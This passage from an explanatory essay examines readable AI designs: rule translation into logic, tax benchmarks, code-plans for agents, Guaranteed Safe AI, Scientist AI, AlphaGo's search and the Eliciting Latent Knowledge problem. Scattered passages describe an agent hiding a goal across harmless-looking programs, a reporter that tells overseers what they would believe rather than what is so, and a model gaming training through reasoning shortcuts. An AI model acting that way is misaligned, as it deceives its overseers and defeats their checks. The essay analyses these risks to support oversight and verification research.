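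Another check, from *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), translates a formula back into ordinary language and then into logic again. A mismatch between the two formulas shows that some meaning was lost. But if the first formula wrongly contains "or", an accurate description of it will contain "or" too, and the check won't detect the mistake.

### How models do when they answer directly

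If a language model could apply the rules reliably by itself, the logic engine would be useful only for audits. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches on US tax returns, using recent models. A return counted as correct only if it met a strict standard.

| Method | GPT-6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38% | 40% | 40% |
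| Direct answer with web search | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| Program written in one pass | 95% | 52.5% | 55% |
| Program revised after test runs | 100% | 95% | 92.5% |

The best approach was clearly to write the rules as a program and test it. Han and colleagues' proposed method, which repairs one cell of the form at a time, also reached 100% with GPT-6 but did worse than ordinary revision with both Claude models. Judging from the percentages, the direct answers and the programs were probably scored on somewhat different numbers of returns, but this difference doesn't explain the large gaps between their scores.

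Errors also accumulate across the cells of a return. Claude Fable 5.1's first programs computed 93.9% of the cells correctly but got only 55% of the returns entirely right.

This task was easier than the refund emails for two reasons. Human-written sample returns gave the correct value for every cell, so the system could locate each mistake. The taxpayers' figures were also already in structured form, so the models had to translate the rules but didn't have to extract facts from a story. An accountant can compare any single cell of the resulting program with its instruction on the form, but few people will read all of its more than 10,000 lines.

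In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite division of work. People had already written the tax rules in the logic language Prolog, and 12 language models only had to translate the facts of each case. All 12 calculated tax more accurately this way than by answering directly. GPT-4o improved from 10% to 82%, though GPT-5.1 gained only one percentage point. On yes-or-no questions, all 12 did better answering directly. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 95% that way and 87% through Prolog.

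Some of the correct direct answers probably came from memory, since the questions had been public for years. When the researchers changed the numbers in the rules and the cases, GPT-5's direct accuracy on yes-or-no questions that involve calculation fell from 98% to 73%. With Prolog, its accuracy stayed at 95%. This is a strong argument for the design in fields where rules change every year, because the logic engine applies the explicit rule even if the model remembers an outdated version.

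The advantage shrinks when the model must also write the rules and has no worked examples or tests to learn from. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tests models on hard cases from tax, baggage, housing and immigration rules. GPT-5.1 got 44% of the tax calculations right by writing a program and 16% by answering directly. On yes-or-no tax questions, its direct answers scored 54 out of 100 and its programs 20. Many of the programs ran without errors but returned the wrong answer. Training a translator to produce right answers may help, but if training rewards nothing else, the translator could also learn reasoning shortcuts like those in the digit sums.

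### Which rules are explicit enough

The design works best when each condition depends on a recorded fact, such as a delivery date, an income or the weight of a bag. US food assistance is a plausible candidate. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) lists income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status among the program's criteria, and California has a manual that explains them in detail. Tax forms are even better candidates because their instructions explain to ordinary people how to compute each line.

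Even rules about numbers can leave choices open. In a widely used test with airline baggage rules, the total fee depends on which bags get the free allowance. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) points out that the official answers assume a way of assigning the allowance that the task never states. *Veritas* (2026) describes another airline task, in which two versions of a coding agent wrote checks for the same booking. One check required zero free bags and the other required one, the official answer. Both lines of code are easy to read, but choosing between them requires knowing that the allowance depends on the customer's membership level.

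Experts also have to make such choices. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes how programmers who turned housing benefit law into code had to make many small interpretive decisions, or "micro-choices". Legal analysis and interviews revealed these decisions, but comparing the program's outputs did not. Formal rules help here because they turn a choice that each clerk used to make silently into a line of code that people can dispute.

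Words such as "reasonable", "hostile" or "good cause" require subjective judgment. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) treats baggage fees, income tax and basketball salary limits as mostly objective, and uses a workplace conduct policy as its boundary case because deciding whether a situation is "safe" is subjective. A formula can state that harassment leads to a warning, but the language model still has to decide what counts as harassment. Nearly all the reasoning would then happen in the translation, as it did in the forklift with the single concept "safe to proceed". "Unopened" is also slightly subjective, since someone has to decide whether an item with a torn outer wrapper counts.

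### Plans written as code

Some agents use the same division for actions. Instead of one logical claim, the language model writes a short program, and a computer executes it. For the refund email, the program might do the following:

1. Look up the order and calculate the days since delivery.
2. Ask a language model whether the email shows that the item is unopened.
3. If the answer is yes and at most 30 days have passed, pay the refund. Otherwise, forward the email to an employee.

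People can read this program before it runs, and the computer will carry out exactly these steps. A reviewer can see that the program never pays after 30 days, and a log can record each value it used. This is an advantage over an agent that describes its plan in prose and then acts separately.

The program still contains an opaque perceiver because its second step calls a language model, and the misread email would lead to the same wrong payment. The choice of plan is also opaque, because the code doesn't show why the model wrote this program instead of one that offers an exchange or asks for a photograph of the box. A reader can judge whether the plan is acceptable but can't recover the reasons for it, and a harmful aim could influence which of several acceptable plans the model picks.

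How much a reviewer can learn from the code depends on the questions it sends to the language model. "Is the item unopened?" is narrow enough to test on labeled emails. If a second step sent the question "Should this customer get a refund?", the model would make the decision and the code wouldn't show why. Long tasks are harder to review because an agent may write a new program after every result. Each program can look harmless even when the agent is using the sequence to pursue a goal that appears in none of them.

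A separate check can limit the damage without explaining the plan. *interwhen* (2026) turns each rule of a policy into a small piece of code that runs before an agent uses a tool. In its refund example, the check fails if the account that would receive the money differs from the one that made the payment. Both values can come from records, so this check doesn't depend on how an email is interpreted. For some rules, the system also produces a proof that the code matches a formal specification. However, a language model wrote that specification from the policy, so a person still has to check the specification against the policy.

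## Proposals for general-purpose AI: readable world models and explicit planning

A store writes its refund policy before anyone builds a chatbot to apply it, but nobody has written rules for everything people might ask a general-purpose AI to do. Three proposals try to keep part of such a system readable. In Guaranteed Safe AI, people can read a description of the world and a safety rule. In Scientist AI, they can read the theories and arguments behind a prediction, and in cognitive emulation, they can see how small components fit together. All three still use neural networks for much more than labeling what a camera records.

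### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, surround an AI system with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world and how uncertain that description is.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

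For the warehouse forklift, the specification might be that it never touches a person while it is moving. The world model might include a top speed of 3 meters per second for the forklift, braking of at least 2 m/s², and people who walk at up to 2 meters per second in any direction. The verifier calculates the worst case. The forklift needs 1.5 seconds and 3²/(2 × 2) = 2.25 meters to stop, and a person walking toward it covers 3 meters in that time. A forklift that brakes whenever someone is within 5.5 meters therefore meets the specification, provided that nobody first appears closer than that.

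This model allows for every direction a person might take instead of predicting one. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such models for human behavior because they doubt that a model of people can be both readable and highly accurate. The drawback is extra caution, since the forklift also stops for people who are walking away.

The AI system can stay opaque because the proof covers what it does, regardless of how a network arrived at the decision to brake. But the specification can reintroduce opacity. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 to level 7, and level 4 is a logical formula that relies on uninterpreted neural networks to link human concepts to physical states. If a network decides what counts as "a person", a perceiver is again feeding a reasoner, and the proof has the same gap as in the ambulance example.

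The world model can also be opaque. On one scale for world models, which runs from 0 to 5, level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, level 3 consists of causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is consistent with the laws of physics.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Its world model is a neural network that generates theories, meaning sets of statements about what causes what. Bayes' rule gives each theory a weight:

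P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The last factor halves with each extra bit of a theory's length, so a theory with ten extra bits of hidden instructions starts out 1,024 times less likely. A second neural network, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories.

Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be as readable as scientific theories, but they write that the inference machine's intuitive answer to a particular question "will generally remain uninterpretable". They compare the machine to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but uses intuition to predict where the water will go. A user could ask for more and more detailed explanations, but the machine would not have produced its first answer by working through them.

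Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a more detailed version, developed at LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. It has three stages:

1. Software rewrites the training text so that "the bridge is safe" becomes "author A wrote that the bridge is safe". Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations enter as facts.
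2. A neural network called the Predictor estimates how likely a statement is to be true. It can answer at once, or a second network, the Explainer, can first propose relevant statements. The Predictor then rates those statements, and the system combines the ratings into an answer.
3. Ordinary code decides what to do with the answer and withholds it if the Predictor estimates too high a risk of harm.

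Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so it gives the Predictor no direct incentive to steer events. People can read the Explainer's statements and the code in the third stage, but they can't see how the Predictor arrives at each statement's probability. Both the answer and the decision to withhold it depend on those probabilities.

### Cognitive emulation

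In the third proposal, the 2023 post *Cognitive Emulation*, the AI company Conjecture sets the goal of building "predictably boundable systems" as a simpler step toward a full solution to AI alignment. Conjecture wants to build AI from components rather than as one powerful network that does everything end to end. It wants to train language models for specific, predictable tasks and use them sparingly.

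For the refund emails, one small language model might extract the delivery date, another might classify the item as opened or unopened, and ordinary code would do the rest. Each model would still be opaque, but its narrow task would limit what it could do unnoticed. The proposal depends on whether people can divide difficult work into such tasks without leaving most of the reasoning to one component.

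### Results by late 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme, Safeguarded AI, that grew out of the same ideas as Guaranteed Safe AI. Its 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work behind a verified "gatekeeper" and to build a consensus that powerful AI should run only behind one. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains that the programme changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA canceled the machine-learning part of the programme, moved its £18 million to tools for mathematical modeling and proof, and chose cybersecurity as the first application. The programme, due to end in 2027, now aims to make software and infrastructure harder to break, a more modest goal than containing a general-purpose AI.

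LawZero's main result so far is a theorem, which Bengio and colleagues published in July 2026. In simplified notation:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialized Predictors by training loss and define R as the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and the actual bound depends on the real values of R and C. They argue that both factors are small, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) mentions experiments that could test the assumptions.

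The paper also leaves an important part of the design unfinished. It lists requirements for the software that separates facts from claims but provides no complete algorithm. Resources are less of a problem. LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing from NVIDIA in July and up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany in September. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the organization plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

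Cognitive emulation is the hardest to assess. Conjecture withheld most technical details from its post because so many other developers were racing to build powerful AI. Its later summary describes "reliable AI macros" for real workflows, which is a method rather than a measured result. A reader commented under the post that because the agenda had little connection to other safety research, it would matter only if the company were extraordinarily successful.

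### Concepts that take reasoning to recognize

The forklift's output "floor wet" is a fairly clear case of perception. A bank might want its perceiver to output "this payment is fraudulent", but no visible feature marks a payment as fraud, so the perceiver has to compare possible explanations for the payment.

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a customer's payment goes to a new recipient at 3 a.m. and takes most of the balance. If that combination is 200 times as likely in a fraud as in an honest payment, the odds of fraud rise from 1:999 to about 1:5, a probability of 17%. But a week earlier, the customer asked the bank how to pay a deposit on an apartment. If that message is ten times as likely when the payment is honest, the odds fall to about 1:50, or 2%.

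If the perceiver gives the reasoner only "fraudulent: 2%", the perceiver has already weighed the evidence and inferred the customer's plans. The rule "block the payment above 50%" is easy to read but contains none of that reasoning. The same problem arises in recognizing someone's intent or a promising step in a proof, which requires guessing how the rest of the proof might go.

The bank could pass on smaller concepts, such as "new recipient" and "night-time payment", and let a readable rule combine them. People could then inspect how the concepts are weighed, but the list of concepts would need an entry for the apartment and for every other innocent reason to empty an account. As with the animal photographs, an incomplete list would make leakage more likely.

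Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper gives a more general reason why the opaque part tends to grow. Stating how something works often takes much less information than answering questions about it. The board game Go has nine rules that fit on one page of code, yet no computer can work out perfect play from them, and strong play takes a large neural network. A system can therefore have a completely readable world model while most of its skill is in the opaque part.

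### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

Go also allows a measurement of how much skill sits in each part. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, combined an explicit search with a learned judgment of positions. For any position, its neural network estimated how promising each move was and who would win. The search then explored possible continuations. At each step, it followed the move a with the highest value of

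Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here P(a) is the network's rating of move a before any search, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N is the total across all moves. Q(a) is the average of the network's estimates for the positions the move led to, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 tries. Move A has a first impression of 0.60, 80 tries and an average of 0.52, which gives 0.52 + 0.60 × 10/81 = 0.594. Move B has a first impression of 0.05, 4 tries and an average of 0.50, which gives 0.50 + 0.05 × 10/5 = 0.600. The search tries B next. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

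Anyone can follow this arithmetic, and a log would show which replies the program considered, but not why the network valued a position at 0.52. The readable layer in Motional's test car had a similar limit.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reported an Elo rating of 5,185 for the full AlphaGo Zero program, which used explicit search, and 3,055 for its network alone, which played the move it gave the highest probability without looking ahead. Under the Elo formula, the network's expected score against the full program is 1/(1 + 10^(2,130/400)), or about one win in 210,000 games.

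But 3,055 is also a high rating. An earlier version of AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015, was rated 3,144 with search. The new network came close to that without any visible steps.

During training, the program played against itself, and the network learned to predict the winner and the moves that the search had chosen. A move that first took a long search to find could later be the network's immediate choice. The next search started from these better predictions and found still better moves for the network to learn from. Reasoning done by the inspectable search in one round of training could be inside the opaque network by the next, so the boundary between perception and reasoning shifted as the system improved.

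Language models now show something similar on a much wider range of tasks. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's study of chain-of-thought monitoring found that this ability correlates closely with improvements in pretraining.

### What is so and what people would believe

A perceiver that can reason may also learn to report the wrong thing. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will record. To find out whether the diamond is still there, people train a "reporter" to answer questions using the AI's internal information. They train it on scenes for which people have supplied the answers.

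A thief who puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera fools anyone watching the screen. The AI's internal information may include the picture and the theft, because it needs them to predict what the camera will record next. The reporter could use this information in either of two ways:

- It reports what is so: the diamond is gone.
- It reports what a person watching the screen would believe: the diamond is there.

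Even careful people can label a scene only with what they believe about it. A truthful reporter and one that imitates people therefore score the same when those beliefs are right, but the imitator scores higher when they are wrong. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 scenes, the truthful reporter's answers differ from 50 labels and the imitator's from none. More careful labeling reduces this advantage, but even with perfect labels the two reporters would only score the same.

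This resembles the reasoning shortcuts in the digit sums, where a misreading fitted every training answer. More sums could expose a misread digit, but more labels can't expose the imitator in cases that people can't judge. Preferring the simpler reporter may not help either. Christiano, Cotra and Xu point out that predicting a person's answer could be easier than translating the AI's internal concepts into human ones.

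The problem grows with the perceiver's ability. A weak perceiver detects little that people miss, so the two kinds of report nearly always match. A stronger one can detect traces of tampering that no person would notice and can model people well enough to predict their mistakes. The reports then differ in the cases where people most need help. The bird classifiers that reproduced their species lists had a much milder form of this fault.

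Some of the specifications in Guaranteed Safe AI raise the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring a chatbot never to give advice it "believes" to be harmful, and note that verifying this would take a reliable way to extract beliefs from an opaque model. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes that detect knowing falsehoods, concedes that it is generally hard to say whether a model believes something. One indirect sign it uses instead is that the model states the truth once the researchers remove an incentive to deny it. Another is that the model could have done well on its training data only by learning the fact. These signs are useful for facts that researchers can already identify, but the vault problem concerns facts that people don't know to look for.

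Scientist AI addresses this more directly by treating what people write as evidence. If a guard writes "the diamond is in place", the training data records only that the guard wrote it. The Predictor separately estimates whether the diamond is in place. If a scale under the display case shows a sudden loss of weight, the best explanation may be that the thief fooled the guard. This improves on training on the guard's answers, because training does not reward the Predictor for repeating them.

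A statement's name still doesn't guarantee its meaning. "The diamond is in place" could come to mean "a careful guard would conclude that the diamond is in place", since either meaning would explain most of what guards write. Where measurements exist, they can distinguish the two. Where there are none, Bengio and colleagues assume that the model will favor the true meaning because it explains more with a simpler account, but they say this assumption needs empirical support.

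In their 2026 paper, they also acknowledge that the problem is "not fully resolved", because the network may contain beliefs that never appear as statements. They argue that safety doesn't depend on a full solution, because to cause a disaster the Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way over many queries, and such patterns should be rare. That is plausible for a hidden plan that needs many separate lies, but a single misreading could also coordinate the errors. If "harm" came to mean "harm that people would notice", the Predictor would underestimate every harm that people wouldn't notice, even without a plan. The bound on dangerous Predictors helps with this only if training does not favor the misreading.

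### Answers that people can check without following the reasoning

Hidden reasoning matters much less when people can check the result. An AI may find a mathematical proof through steps that nobody can reconstruct, but a proof checker tests every line of the finished proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for such a checker, so people need to trust only that code and the statement being proved. The checker would reject a false proof even if an AI produced it to deceive them.

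The same applies to some software. An AI can translate a program from C into Rust, and a verifier can prove that both versions behave identically for every allowed input. Ammann hopes to extend the method to physical equipment controlled by neural networks, with AI searching for a certificate that is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a network controls a boiler. The hard part is proving that each step shrinks the gap between the temperature and its target to at most 0.8 of its previous size. Given that proof, the temperature can never drift away from the target, whatever the network computes internally.

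Ammann also cites practical evidence for this approach from a programme run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

However, a check covers only what the specification mentions, which was also a weakness of the refund proofs. A program that provably sorts a list of customers might also send the list to a stranger, unless the specification forbids it. For the bank's payment, nobody has a formal definition of fraud to check against. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and their assumptions as AI takes over the proving, so part of the ARIA programme studies how people can review them.

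### Guarantees about the physical world

Another objection to proofs about boilers and forklifts is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, partly because small differences can grow into large ones. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this objection themselves.

They reply first that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least

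(1 − ε)^n

This openly accounts for the model's errors, but the guarantee can weaken quickly. With an error rate of one in 10,000 per step, the guaranteed probability falls to 37% after 10,000 steps. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes that many steps in about 17 minutes. To keep the probability at 99% over the same 10,000 steps, the model could be wrong only about once in a million steps.

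Their second reply is that an AI can threaten humanity through complicated plans only if such plans work reliably, which implies that sufficiently accurate models are possible. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that no such model could exist, but it doesn't show that people could read the model or get it out of the AI, which is the vault problem again. Causing harm can also take less knowledge than ruling it out. Someone can poison a water supply with one known toxin, while a proof that a new molecule is harmless has to cover everything it might do in the body. Dalrymple and colleagues grant that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that have to come from data.

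The third reply is the most convincing. Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit, so that people can dispute them and monitors can test them during operation. Any guarantee then holds only if those assumptions do. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. One proposed remedy is to extend verification to sensors, memory and processors.

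The case is strongest for devices with a narrow function. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably reject logins without the correct credentials and DNA synthesizers that provably can't produce certain pathogens. Neither requires a model of society or a definition of harm.

### Narrow perceivers and partly readable plans

Designers can also limit hidden reasoning by giving a perceiver little to reason about. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that learns only from mathematics and computer science and can act only by adding proved statements to a library. It may find proofs in ways nobody understands, but it would learn little about the people or institutions it might otherwise manipulate. A network that reports only whether a valve is open is safer still, because engineers can test it on thousands of labeled examples and its task doesn't require a model of what its operators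 believe.

Narrow detectors can miss relevant information. In the bank example, separate detectors for new recipients and unusual hours would miss the apartment, and a detector that reads the customer's messages is no longer narrow. Scientist AI uses a Predictor with broad knowledge but restricts it in other ways, such as giving it no memory between queries. This makes a long scheme harder to carry out but doesn't make individual judgments easier to interpret.

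Partly readable reasoning is still useful in these cases. A log of AlphaGo Zero's search can show that the search never examined the opponent's best reply, though not why the network rated that move poorly. From the Explainer's statements, a bank employee could see that the fraud estimate depends on a customer being abroad, call the customer, and correct that statement if it is wrong. Bengio and colleagues add that training penalizes explanations whose probabilities don't fit together, which discourages plausible stories that don't support their conclusions. The employee can't rule out that the Predictor also used unstated information, but a wrong statement is easier to check and correct than an unexplained estimate of 2%.
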